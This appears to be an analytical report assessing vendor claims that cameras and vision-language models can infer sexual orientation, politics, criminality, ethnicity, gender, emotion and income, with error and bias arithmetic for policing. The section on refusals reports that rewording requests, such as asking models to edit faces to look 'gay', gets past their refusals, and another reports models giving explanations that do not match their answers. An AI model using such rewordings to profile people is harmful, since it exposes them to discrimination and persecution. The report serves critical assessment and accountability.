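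Kosinski and Wang's last argument is harder to dismiss. They write that even if the whole difference comes from grooming and style, gay people face much the same threat to their privacy, because many of these choices are unconscious and difficult to give up. This seems right for photographs that people post. It is much less clear for a street camera, because the operator sets the angle and exposure, and the background is the same for everyone. That leaves clothing, glasses, beards, make-up and expression. Predictions based on a few of these, shown in the last row of the table, are close to guessing for men.

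Many critics call this work a revival of physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from the face, which has long been used to support racist theories. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* makes the charge in its title. Kosinski and Wang reply that physiognomists may have been right about some things by accident, and that modern studies find some information about character in faces.

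The reply is fair as an argument about numbers, because an idea's bad history can't refute an AUC. The objection is stronger against using an AUC to support a theory of human nature. Wang and Kosinski used a second program, trained to tell men from women, and treated its estimate that a face was female as a measure of femininity. By this measure, gay men's faces were more feminine and lesbians' more masculine, which the researchers connected to hormones before birth. But such a program can respond to a beard or lipstick as easily as to the shape of a jaw. The original paper said that the findings "advance our understanding of the origins of sexual orientation", but *Author Note* insists that the study is not about origins at all.

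### Political orientation

The evidence on politics is more extensive and in some ways better. Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, used one profile picture from each of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. Most of the pictures came from a dating site and about a tenth from Facebook. The method was again to apply a simple set of weights to the output of an off-the-shelf recognition program.

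In the largest group, American dating-site users, the software correctly sorted 72% of pairs made up of one liberal and one conservative. Kosinski gives 55% for human judges, but that figure comes from a review of earlier studies in which people looked at different faces, so the comparison is loose.

Age, gender and ethnicity explain some of the result, since older people, men and white people in America lean conservative. When Kosinski compared only pairs who matched on all three, the success rate fell to between 65% and 71%, depending on the group. The match was approximate, because a program estimated these traits from the pictures and its four ethnic categories did not include Latinos. Weights from one country or website also worked on the others, with an average success rate of 68%, so the software was probably not just picking up the quirks of one website. Leuner's thesis has no comparable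 test.

Still, the task was easier than classifying everyone a camera sees, because Kosinski left out about half of the dating site's users, who had described themselves as centrist, libertarian, green or something else, or didn't know. He also tested some visible cues separately. Head angle alone was enough to sort 58% of pairs correctly, facial expression 57%, and all the measured cues together 59%. He concedes that better measurements of such temporary features might account for the whole effect.

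Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024), in *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images of expressionless faces*, dealt with much of this by taking the photographs themselves. They brought 591 people into a laboratory, had them remove make-up and jewellery and pull back their hair, and photographed them from the front with neutral expressions. After the researchers removed the effects of age, gender and ethnicity, the software's predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with people's scores on a political questionnaire. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

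If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.22 puts two randomly chosen people in the right order about 57% of the time. The 2021 figures aren't directly comparable because they left out people in the middle of the political range. If each pair had one person from the most liberal quarter and one from the most conservative quarter, the same correlation would give about 66%. A modest political signal therefore seems to remain when photographs are taken under controlled conditions. No one has shown the same for sexual orientation in the three studies above.

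Human raters did as well as the software in the laboratory, with a correlation of 0.21. The software no longer had a large lead over people, although it had only 591 faces to learn from. When the researchers applied their model to ordinary pictures of 3,401 politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.13, which means the model ranked roughly 54% of random pairs correctly. The conservatives in the laboratory tended to have larger lower faces. Body weight or bone structure could explain this, and either would be a poor reason to label the politics of someone in a public place.

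### Criminality

Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, in *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* (2016), made the strongest claims, though their data were the weakest. They used 1,856 photographs of Chinese men and reported that their best program distinguished "criminals" from "non-criminals" with nearly 90% accuracy. Accuracy here means the share of correct labels, so a program that called everyone a non-criminal would have scored 61%. In a passage quoted by Dawei Wang, Wu and Zhang suggested that such software might discover "very delicate and elusive nuances" in faces that are linked to innate traits.

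The 730 pictures of criminals came from the police, some from wanted notices and the rest from a city police department. The other 1,126 pictures, of non-criminals, came from the web. Any difference between the police and web pictures, such as the lighting, the collar, the file compression or a smile in a picture chosen for an employer's site, was therefore also a difference between criminals and non-criminals. Wu and Zhang stressed that the police pictures were ordinary identity photographs, not mugshots. That helps a little, but no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of criminality from the effect of the source when every criminal's picture came from the police and every non-criminal's came from the web.

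The second problem, which better photographs would not solve, is the label "criminal". A conviction or a wanted notice records the decisions of police and courts, who also see people's faces. If men with a certain look attract more suspicion, software trained on those records will reproduce that bias, and police who act on its flags will add more such men to the next set of records. Researchers studying sexual orientation or politics could at least ask people about themselves, but nobody can correct the "criminal" label for offenders whom the police never caught, some of whom may have avoided suspicion because they look innocent.

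### A warning or an advertisement?

Kosinski and Wang say they tested methods that companies and governments already had, and did not build a tool for invading privacy. They say the results disturbed them and they published to warn gay people and lawmakers. They point out that Facebook stopped showing people's "Likes" publicly within weeks of a 2013 paper in which Kosinski showed how much Likes revealed. The danger they describe is real, since Leuner counts at least eight countries where homosexuality or homosexual acts can carry the death penalty.

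The psychologist Alexander Todorov, one of the critics above, objected that even talking about such software could encourage repressive governments to try it, as Leuner reports. A man whom the police wrongly label as gay is in just as much danger when the program is inaccurate, so it matters how strongly the findings are stated. There is decent support for warning people that someone with several of their profile pictures can guess their orientation better than chance. *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), the journal version of Dawei Wang's work, also has decent support for its advice that blurring or covering the face in a posted picture is not reliable protection. Quoting "91% accuracy" without mentioning the pairs or the five photographs overstates the result in a way that would suit a vendor. These studies offer no support for Kosinski's further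 prediction, reported by Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors, that software would soon measure intelligence and criminal inclinations from faces.

### The test for an assessor

Suppose the vendor in the invented city tells the council that its software can detect political leaning or "criminal intent", and cites a high score from its own tests. The council should check whether the result still holds after three changes.

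**New cameras.** The vendor should train the software on pictures from one source and test it on pictures from another. Within each source, the pictures of people with and without the trait must come from the same cameras. Wu and Zhang's data do not meet this requirement at all, and neither do most of Leuner's.

Results can change when a method is tested on a new population. Wang and Kosinski studied only white Americans, and their classifier was more accurate for men. In Leuner's more varied group, accuracy was higher for women, and different parts of the face predicted sexual orientation. A test for this city needs people who resemble its residents, including the moderates whom the political studies excluded.

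**Controlled photographs.** If everyone has the same background, lighting and expression in their photographs, any remaining signal is more likely to come from the face. Of the studies here, only the one with 591 people controlled for all three, and the remaining signal was weak.

For an easier check, based on Dawei Wang's experiment, the council can ask the vendor to black out every face and run the test again. If the score hardly changes, the software is detecting something other than faces, and the vendor should be able to explain what it is.

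Even a result that passes these tests may not hold for street cameras. Leuner excluded pictures with the eyes less than 40 pixels apart or the head turned more than 15 degrees to the side. On a pedestrian 100 pixels tall, the eyes are about four pixels apart, and most people aren't looking at the camera. A vendor who has tested detection of a hidden trait only on profile pictures has not shown that the city's cameras can detect it, and the council can turn down that part of the upgrade without considering the other four questions.

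## Testing claims about ethnicity, gender, emotion and surroundings

Most onlookers form an impression of a person's ethnicity, gender and mood at a glance, which makes these traits look easier to detect than political opinion. Those impressions can be wrong, and software that repeats them will be wrong about the same people. A vendor can still get high scores for such software by testing it against onlookers' impressions.

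### Ethnicity

Software learns ethnic categories, like the label "carrying a bag", from pictures that annotators have labelled. It therefore predicts which label those annotators would have chosen. If they got one face in ten wrong, software that matched how every person describes their own ethnicity would score 90% against the annotators' labels, while software that reproduced those labels, mistakes included, would score 100%.

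An assessor usually can't find out who the annotators were or what instructions they followed. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) examined the documentation of 92 image databases for facial analysis and found no consistent set of racial categories. A woman from Kazakhstan might be labelled "Asian" in one database, "Central Asian" in another and "other" in a third. Most database creators cited no source for their categories and did not describe how annotators applied them.

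Onlookers also disagree about whether a picture reveals ethnicity. In *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 17 people answer yes/no questions about what someone could infer from 65 pictures, with two or three people judging each picture. They agreed more than 90% of the time about medical and financial information, but only 55% to 68% of the time about subjective matters such as race, emotional state and lifestyle. Two people answering at random would agree 50% of the time. The sample is small, and people were asked whether a picture revealed ethnicity, not which ethnicity it revealed. Still, such low agreement is a weak basis for software that is supposed to label everyone's ethnicity.

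The best-known accuracy figures come from China, where police have used software to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, found that a draft government guideline from 2017 required the software to be only 70% accurate. According to Healy's (2021) testimony to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, the Ministry of Public Security listed "Uyghur" as a value that face software should recognise, in what appears to be the same draft. The 70% figure means little without the share of Uyghurs in the test crowd, because a program that never flagged anyone would be more than 70% accurate if Uyghurs made up less than 30% of the crowd.

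Other figures are higher. IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards* reports that a Chinese academic study reached at most 78% on frontal photographs, using the area around the eyes, nose and mouth. The camera maker Hikvision advertised at least 90% for sex, ethnicity and skin colour, on a product page that it deleted after IPVM asked about it. None of these numbers comes from an independent test on street footage. IPVM expected serious errors there because the differences that Uyghur detection relies on are subtle and unreliable, unlike glasses, which sit in a known place on the face. The prediction is reasonable, though IPVM based it on its general experience of testing video software.

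### Gender

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the classic but now dated test of gender software, ran three commercial classifiers on a set of faces chosen to balance gender and skin type. The classifiers got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong up to 34.7% of the time, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. This gap could easily have gone unnoticed on two of the usual test sets, in which about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin.

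After Buolamwini and Gebru's test, the companies updated their products and substantially narrowed the gaps, according to the summary in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). The 34.7% figure is therefore out of date as an error rate for software on sale today. But this improvement followed a public test of named products, and a council has no reason to assume a similar improvement in a product that nobody has tested in that way.

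Later results suggest that the pattern of errors has changed. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) compared Amazon's Rekognition with two free programs, InsightFace and DeepFace. All three made more mistakes on pictures of women, especially women categorised as unattractive, and DeepFace had the widest gap. A vendor could eliminate differences in accuracy between skin tones and still have software that works best on women who resemble those in its training pictures.

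Test sets also include few people with darker skin. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used software to estimate skin tones in widely used face collections, on a ten-step scale from light to dark. None had a significant share of people in the five darkest steps, including collections that researchers had built to test fairness. Overall accuracy can therefore hide a high error rate for people with darker skin. If they make up 5% of a test set, and the software gets 30% of them wrong but only 2% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is still 96.6%.

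Gender classifiers make more mistakes about transgender people. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) reprints results from a 2019 test of services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on Instagram photographs, sorted by the gender hashtag that people had put on their own pictures. On average, the services correctly labelled 98.3% of the photographs tagged as women, 97.6% of those tagged as men, 87.3% of those tagged as trans women and 70.5% of those tagged as trans men. These were clear pictures of faces, so a street camera would probably do worse. The services may have improved since 2019, but any service that offers only "male" and "female", as these did, will be wrong about every non-binary person.

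*Fairness through Feedback* argues that gender is a matter of how people identify themselves. Whether or not a council accepts that view, software can estimate whether onlookers would take someone for a man or a woman, and an assessor can test those estimates. But the software cannot check its answer against the person's own account, and it disproportionately mislabels people for whom a wrong label in front of a police officer may be humiliating or dangerous.

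### Emotion

Emotion software typically measures facial movements, such as a lowered brow or raised corners of the mouth, and then translates the pattern into a word such as "angry". The software may measure the movements quite well, but its translation of them into emotions is less reliable.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research on that step. It examined whether people who feel an emotion usually make the expected face, which corresponds to the true-positive rate, and whether they make that face mainly when they feel that emotion, which corresponds to the false-positive rate. Facial movements did poorly on both. Angry people scowled roughly 30% of the time, which is more than chance, but a perfect scowl detector would still miss about 70% of them. It would also flag people who were scowling because they were concentrating or had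 the sun in their eyes.

*Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled studies that recorded both people's emotions and their facial expressions. The full expected expression accompanied the emotion in about 13% of cases. Counting partial expressions raised this to 23%.

There is also evidence that faces do carry some information about what is going on. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) used software to study 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each kind of expression tended to occur in particular settings, such as weddings or sports competitions, and about 70% of this pattern held across 12 regions of the world. But a pattern across millions of videos is little help in judging one person, and a camera operator can tell a wedding from a football match without face analysis.

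High accuracy scores in a brochure usually don't resolve this objection. The software has learned to recognise acting if actors posed the test pictures, or what annotators call angry if annotators labelled them. Barrett and colleagues point out that people agree much more when they choose from a short list of emotion words than when they describe a face freely. A fair test would compare the software's results with what the people in the pictures said they felt at the time. A vendor who claims to detect stress or hostile intent on a street needs the same kind of evidence, which is harder to get.

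### Reading the whole scene

Vision-language models can use everything in the picture, including furniture, signs and what people are doing. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more careful tests of what this adds. It used 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had already posted on social media. Seven models had to infer seven facts about the person who made each video, and 60 human participants did the same for ten videos each. Both the models and the participants could answer "unknown", though the participants did so only for location.

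The paper calls the models' abilities superhuman. For each fact, the best model beat the human average, for example by 77% to 30% on occupation. But GPT-4o-mini, the model that scored 77%, named an occupation in only 3.5% of cases and answered "unknown" in the rest. A model that answers so selectively should be right more often than people who answer every question.

The table shows results for one model, Qwen-VL-Max, on the full videos. The last column multiplies its accuracy by the share of videos for which it gave an answer.

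| Fact about the video's maker | Humans right | Model right when it answered | Model gave an answer | Model right, out of all videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 67% | 79% | 74% | 59% |
| Age band | 56% | 50% | 81% | 40% |
| Education | 38% | 36% | 71% | 25% |
| Marital status | 48% | 67% | 37% | 24% |
| Income band | 23% | 18% | 74% | 14% |
| Home location | 31% | 37% | 74% | 28% |
| Occupation | 30% | 35% | 76% | 27% |

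In the last column, the model scores lower than the humans on everything except location, where the humans also skipped a third of the videos. A related model, Qwen-VL-Plus, skipped far fewer videos and roughly matched the humans on education, income and occupation. The last column is a harsh measure of a model's judgment, because "unknown" is the right response to a video with no clues, but it is a fair measure of the results an operator would get from labelling everyone.

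The humans were also a weak benchmark. On marital status, they were right less often than someone who always answered "single", which would have been correct about 52% of the time. On income, which had six bands, Qwen-VL-Max was right 18% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing.

These results carry over badly to street cameras because they come from personal recordings. Accuracy fell from 44% in close-ups to 37% in long shots, and accuracy for gender fell by about 21 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues counted a shot as long if the person filled less than 10% of the frame, but a pedestrian 100 pixels tall and 40 wide fills only about 0.2% of a high-definition frame. The videos also showed people's homes, meals and belongings, and their makers had chosen what to film and how. In one case the model inferred that the maker was a woman partly from slow, low camera movements over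 stone railings and reflections in water, and that she was single because no companion appeared. A fixed camera on a pole doesn't provide such clues. However, the models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

### Explanations that don't match the answers

A model can generate reasons for its answers, and a vendor may offer these as a way to audit the system. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such reasons were true. They prompted a model to list the objects behind each inference and how much each had contributed. They then obscured every object of a listed kind in the videos and repeated the question. If those objects had contributed, accuracy should have fallen.

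The importance the model assigned to an object sometimes matched the effect of hiding it. The model gave televisions a large role in guessing income, and hiding them lowered accuracy by 5 points. But it also gave mobile phones a 93% contribution to guesses about location, and hiding them raised accuracy by 8.6 points, because the phones had been misleading the model. Across objects, the correlation between assigned and measured importance was 0.71 for gender, 0.35 for occupation and 0.17 for location, where it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

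The models' stated confidence was no more dependable. With sampled frames, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers about gender tended to be right when its confidence was high, but this relationship disappeared with the full video. One Qwen model's confidence was higher for occupations it got wrong than for those it got right.

Hiding the person in the video made the model's guesses about occupation, age and gender worse, but had no significant effect on its guesses about education, marital status, income or location. It had based those four mostly on the surroundings, which cannot distinguish between people passing the same street camera. An officer who reads "probably low income, based on clothing and setting" should treat the explanation as another guess by the same model. The council can require the vendor to repeat the test with the person hidden on the city's own footage.

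### Joining clues from many pictures

An operator may have hundreds of pictures to draw on, even though a single one may reveal little. Sun and colleagues found that many models could link clues about invented people across a few tidy images. *PAL-Bench* (Yan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used a messier version of the task, with generated photo albums for 50 invented people. The albums averaged 733 photographs each, of which only about 13% contained important evidence. The systems received captions, dates, rough locations, any readable text and a number for each recurring face. They had to work out facts about the album's owner and name the other people.

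The best system, which the researchers built themselves, recovered about 61% of the facts about the owner. It did much worse with other people. It found 48% of those who recurred in the albums and matched 56% of the people it found to the right face, so it got roughly a quarter of the total right. In one comparison, giving a model six extra rounds of summarising raised the share of owner facts it recovered from 40% to 48% but lowered its score for matching names to faces from 0.23 to 0.08, where 1 is perfect.

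Text on receipts, badges and messages supplied much of the information about the albums' owners. Removing the text cut the share of facts by 26.5 percentage points, while removing the faces left it about the same but made it impossible to name anyone. Text appeared in 82% of the pictures in the invented albums, compared with a median of 17% when ten volunteers checked their own albums. Street footage presumably contains even less readable text about any one person, though a name badge or company lanyard would count.

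*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) also used invented people, with text as well as pictures, and found an even wider spread of scores across traits. Gemini scored 99.82 for sex, but no model reached 6 for income. An assessor should therefore ignore any single figure for "profiling accuracy", because averaging such different scores hides how accurate a model is on each trait.

### When models refuse

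Some models refuse to answer questions about people's private traits, and a vendor may present this as a safeguard, but refusal rates vary widely between models. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 refused about 45% of the questions that required linking clues to a person, while Qwen3-VL refused about 1%. GPT-5 was right 91% of the time when it did answer, so its low overall score was due to refusals rather than a lack of ability.

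The refusal rate also varied with reasoning effort and language, which have nothing to do with privacy. GPT-5 refused 30% of the questions at its lowest reasoning effort and 68% at its highest. At medium effort, it refused 43% in English and 56% in Chinese. An operator who chose low effort to save money would also lose much of the protection, perhaps without realising it.

Models can also refuse more often for some ethnic groups than for others. *VISTA* (2026) compared six models on pictures of people from five groups. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65% of the time for Asian people and 49% for Middle Eastern people. Qwen2-VL refused 51% of the time for Asian people and 35% for Black people. The other four models hardly ever refused. A city that used Phi-3.5-Vision or Qwen2-VL would unintentionally label some ethnic groups more often than others.

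A model that refuses a request may comply with a reworded version. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) tested one Google model and one OpenAI model on AI-generated faces. Both consistently refused to say whether a person was gay or straight, and they refused more than 90% of the time when asked which of two people was more likely to be gay. But the Google model almost never refused to edit a face to look "gay" or "straight", and the OpenAI model refused only 17% to 30% of such requests, sometimes complying on a second try. A separate classifier could tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones with 83% to 88% accuracy, so the models evidently had a stereotype that their refusals had hidden.

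Tsaprazlis and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash whether a trait was *inferable* from a picture, a wording chosen partly to avoid refusals. *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) reviews earlier work that found that simple changes to a question could get round safeguards, and that many open models did not refuse in the first place.

A model may also describe traits that nobody asked about. *PrivMark* (2026) includes a test that asks a model a general question about a picture and counts every mention of age, gender, race, eye colour or weight. By this count, the caption "a young Black woman waits at a bus stop" contains three disclosures. If the city's software stores such captions, users can find people by race through description search, even if nobody ever asked the model about race.

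A model that refuses to answer questions about groups is hard for auditors to test for bias. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by attaching a person's picture to an unrelated task, such as writing a story, and comparing the results for different kinds of people. None of the models refused. A council's auditor could test the vendor's model in the same way.

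### What to accept, test and reject

The council in the invented city can accept a vendor's claims to detect things directly visible in the image, such as a green coat, a wheelchair, a smile or the words on a placard, as long as the people in the vendor's test pictures were about as small and blurred as those on the city's cameras.

Claims about apparent gender and age band need a local test. The council could recruit volunteers, ask them their age and gender, and have them walk past its own cameras by day and after dark. It needs enough people in each group it wants to compare, including darker-skinned women and transgender people. With 200 people in a group and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. With 20 people it is about 13 points, so the test would reveal only very serious problems.

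A vendor that claims to detect ethnicity is claiming both that its software sorts faces much as local annotators would and that the resulting label is the person's ethnicity. The vendor may be able to show the first, and a local test could check it. The council should reject the second, and any use that depends on it.

It should also reject claims to read emotion, stress or intent from a face, and claims to infer income, education, occupation or marital status from a passer-by's appearance. A uniform may reveal an occupation, but then the software should report the uniform rather than infer the job. A vendor who disagrees about emotion can ask a few hundred people how they felt when they walked past the camera, and publish how their answers compare with the software's results.

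## Calculating what a flag means in a crowd

A vendor may argue that software only modestly better than chance is good enough, because police would treat a flag only as a starting point. The council can check this with arithmetic before the software is installed. Suppose 3% of the 100,000 people who pass the invented city's cameras each day have some hidden trait, so 3,000 have it and 97,000 do not. Suppose also, generously to the vendor, that the software does as well on the street as Wang and Kosinski's did on men's dating photographs, with an AUC of 0.81 from one picture or 0.91 from five.

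### From an AUC to a number of people

Working out precision from an AUC requires a cut-off and an assumption about how the scores are spread, here again two bell curves of equal width, with the curve for people who have the trait shifted upwards. Call the shift d and measure it in standard deviations, the standard unit for the width of a bell curve. For an AUC of 0.81 and a false-positive rate of 10%, the steps are:

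1. Find the shift. If you draw one person at random from each group, the difference between their scores averages d and has a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero, which equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. An AUC of 0.81 gives d/√2 = 0.878, so d = 1.24.
2. Place the cut-off. It goes 1.28 standard deviations above the average score of people without the trait, because 10% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.
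3. Find the true-positive rate. The cut-off is 1.28 − 1.24 = 0.04 standard deviations above the average score of people with the trait, and 48% of their curve lies beyond it.
4. Count people. The software rightly flags 48% of 3,000, or about 1,450, and wrongly flags 10% of 97,000, or 9,700. Precision is 1,450/11,150, or 13%.

A spreadsheet can do the first three steps with the functions NORM.S.INV and NORM.S.DIST. The table repeats the calculation for a stricter cut-off and for the higher AUC.

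| AUC | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 10% | 48% | 1,450 | 9,700 | 13% |
| 0.81 | 1% | 14% | 420 | 970 | 30% |
| 0.91 | 10% | 73% | 2,190 | 9,700 | 18% |
| 0.91 | 1% | 33% | 1,000 | 970 | 51% |

A precision of 30% is ten times better than picking people at random, which would be right 3% of the time. That might be accurate enough for deciding who gets a leaflet. But if the flag leads to a police stop, seven of every ten people stopped will not have the trait, and the software will miss 86% of the people who have it. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and the 1% rows are the most sensitive to this because they depend on the extreme ends of the curves. The council should therefore ask for actual counts at the cut-off its police would use.

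There is a shortcut for judging other claims:

right flags / wrong flags = (people with the trait / people without it) × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

When 3,000 people have the trait and 97,000 don't, the true-positive rate must be about 32 times the false-positive rate for half the flags to be correct. If only 0.3% of passers-by had the trait, the second row's precision would fall from 30% to 4%.

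Most of a system's alerts can be correct even when its targets are rare, provided its false-positive rate is low enough. According to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which briefs British MPs, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition in 2024–25 were correct. That is a precision of 99.5%, although far fewer than 1% of the people scanned can have been on the watchlist. The false-positive rate was 0.0003%, or three in a million, and no study of hidden traits has come close to that.

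### Ten cameras instead of one

Most people will pass more than one camera. Suppose each passer-by appears on ten, the false-positive rate is 1% per camera, and one flag is enough to raise an alert. If the errors were independent, a person without the trait would have a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99^10) of being flagged at least once. The number of people wrongly flagged each day would rise from 970 to about 9,300. The software would also flag more of the people with the trait (78% at an AUC of 0.81), but precision would fall from 30% to 20%.

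The errors are unlikely to be independent, because each person passes every camera with the same beard, glasses and coat. If the errors were completely dependent, all ten cameras would wrongly flag the same 970 people, and would flag them again whenever they walked to work.

Wang and Kosinski's results allow a rough estimate of how correlated the errors are across photographs of the same man. If the errors on five photographs had been independent, averaging the scores would have raised the AUC from 0.81 to about 0.975. It rose only to 0.91, which fits a correlation of roughly 0.3 between the errors on any two photographs. At that correlation, even unlimited pictures would raise the AUC only to about 0.95. The correlation is probably higher for street cameras, since ten pictures from one walk show the same clothes on the same day.

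A vendor therefore cannot promise that more cameras will average out the mistakes. If the software reacts to a woman's glasses, it may flag her twenty times, and an officer may mistake the repeated alerts for mounting evidence against her.

### When one group gets more of the errors

Suppose 10,000 of the daily passers-by belong to an ethnic minority, and the trait is as common among them as among everyone else. The software catches 14% of people with the trait in both groups, but its false-positive rate is 2% for the minority and 1% for the rest. It wrongly flags 194 people from the minority and 873 others. The minority makes up 10% of the crowd but gets 18% of the wrongful flags, and the same share of wrongful stops if officers stop everyone flagged. A flag is also weaker evidence against someone from the minority, because precision is 18% for the minority and 30% for everyone else, but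 the officer's phone shows the same alert for both groups.

The best measurements of such gaps come from face matching. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a National Physical Laboratory test commissioned by the British government, examined the software that police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. Researchers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody pictures, balanced by sex and ethnic group. In 3,914 of the searches, the volunteer was not in the collection, so any face the software returned was wrong.

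With the cut-off at 0.8, the software returned a wrong face in 0.04% of these searches for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Among Black volunteers, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. With the cut-off at 0.9, the software returned no wrong faces, but it found only 92% of the people who were in the collection. Police evidently used a different setting, because the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test gives a figure of over 99% for theirs.

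These rates are less precise than they look. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and each volunteer supplied several pictures. Errors on the same person tend to repeat, so a few women may account for many of the false matches. The software dates from 2020, and its maker has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. But the test pictures were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and a blurred still from a street camera would probably produce more errors.

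The gap has appeared in more than one product. Computer Weekly reported that in the laboratory's earlier test of a rival program, NeoFace, lower cut-offs produced more false positives overall and a significant excess among Black people. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, reports that Essex Police paused live facial recognition after finding possible accuracy and bias problems.

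The Home Office has bought a replacement for the database software and says police can run it at settings with no significant difference between groups. But in November 2026 HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), a news summary that draws on the Guardian's coverage, quotes the findings. The inspectors looked only at searches of stored images, not at live cameras or trait detection.

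Even with equal error rates, some groups can be wrongly flagged more often than others, because the number of wrongful flags also depends on whom the cameras scan. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid ran face matching mainly in disproportionately non-white neighbourhoods, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Customers there would have faced more false accusations than customers elsewhere even if the software had the same error rate for everyone.

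### How stops come to justify more stops

Unequal attention can also sustain itself through police records. Suppose the city has two districts, North and South, and in each, 5% of the people police stop are carrying something illegal. Last year police made 600 stops in North and 400 in South, only because the station is in North, and found 30 offenders in North and 20 in South. A planner who divides each year's 1,000 stops in proportion to the previous year's finds will keep assigning 600 to North, and the records will seem to justify the imbalance.

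If the planner instead moves 100 stops a year to whichever district had more finds, North gets 700 stops and then 800, and the gap in finds grows from 10 to 20 and then to 30. An auditor can detect the error by dividing finds by stops, which gives 5% in both districts every year. That check works for weapons or drugs, because a search shows whether somebody has them, but not for a label such as "hostile intent", because finding nothing in a stop does not prove the label wrong.

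Software can make the loop harder to see. As with the "criminal" label, a model that the vendor retrains on the results of stops will learn mostly from people the old model flagged. Face databases also reinforce the loop, because an arrest adds someone's picture to the collection that police search next time. A group that police arrest more often therefore has more faces available for a false match. The inspectors found that forces had also kept custody pictures they should have deleted.

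Figures from South Wales are consistent with part of this account. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026) reports that people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those whose faces officers chose to scan with a phone in 2025, compared with about 7% of the area's population and 11% of the people arrested there. Officers chose these people before the software ran, so the algorithm did not directly cause the disparity. One year of data on 271 people cannot show a loop either. But the arrest figure is not a neutral benchmark, because it partly reflects earlier decisions about whom to stop.

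### Harm from wrong flags and from right ones

So far the harm has come from mistakes, which better software could reduce. Where police prosecute gay men, though, a correct flag does as much harm as a wrong one.

The table shows how an improvement can make this worse. At a false-positive rate of 1%, raising the AUC from 0.81 to 0.91 leaves the number of people wrongly flagged each day at 970, while the number rightly flagged more than doubles, from 420 to 1,000. The operator could instead raise the cut-off until the software again catches only 14% of people with the trait. Wrongful flags would then fall to about 140 a day, and precision would rise to 75%. The operator chooses between these outcomes, so a council that hears "the new version is more accurate" still has to find out where the police will set the cut-off.

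### Whether a human check solves it

The standard reply is that software only suggests and people decide. The Home Office's *Summary*, for example, states that a trained user and then an investigating officer must look at every possible match and seek other evidence before acting. In face matching, this is a real safeguard when people follow it, because they can compare two pictures and find out whether the suspect was in town that day.

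The inspectors found that people did not always follow it. According to Bot Mutiny, some investigators did not know that search results "were intelligence rather than evidence", and some did too little checking before they acted. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they acted inappropriately. Some users had also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

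Facial searches often return a possible match, which can mislead officers. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face-comparison software, the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That figure doesn't measure how many of the returned faces belonged to the right person. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted only 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 searches by Police Scotland, about 2%. The two figures count different things, so one can't be divided by the other, but a possible match clearly falls well short of identifying a suspect.

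American cases show how serious the failures can be. The Federation of American Scientists describes how police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a partly hidden face. Nine such wrongful arrests were publicly known in the United States by March 2026, most of them of Black people. That is few compared with the thousands of arrests that have followed face searches, but it includes only documented cases. In Britain, the APCC (2025), which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said it was "more by luck than design" that the database's bias was not known to have harmed any individuals.

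Better training would help with officers who skip the checks, but less with errors that people cannot see. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the software is often better than people at comparing faces and tends to fail on difficult cases, where a human reviewer may be unable to correct it.

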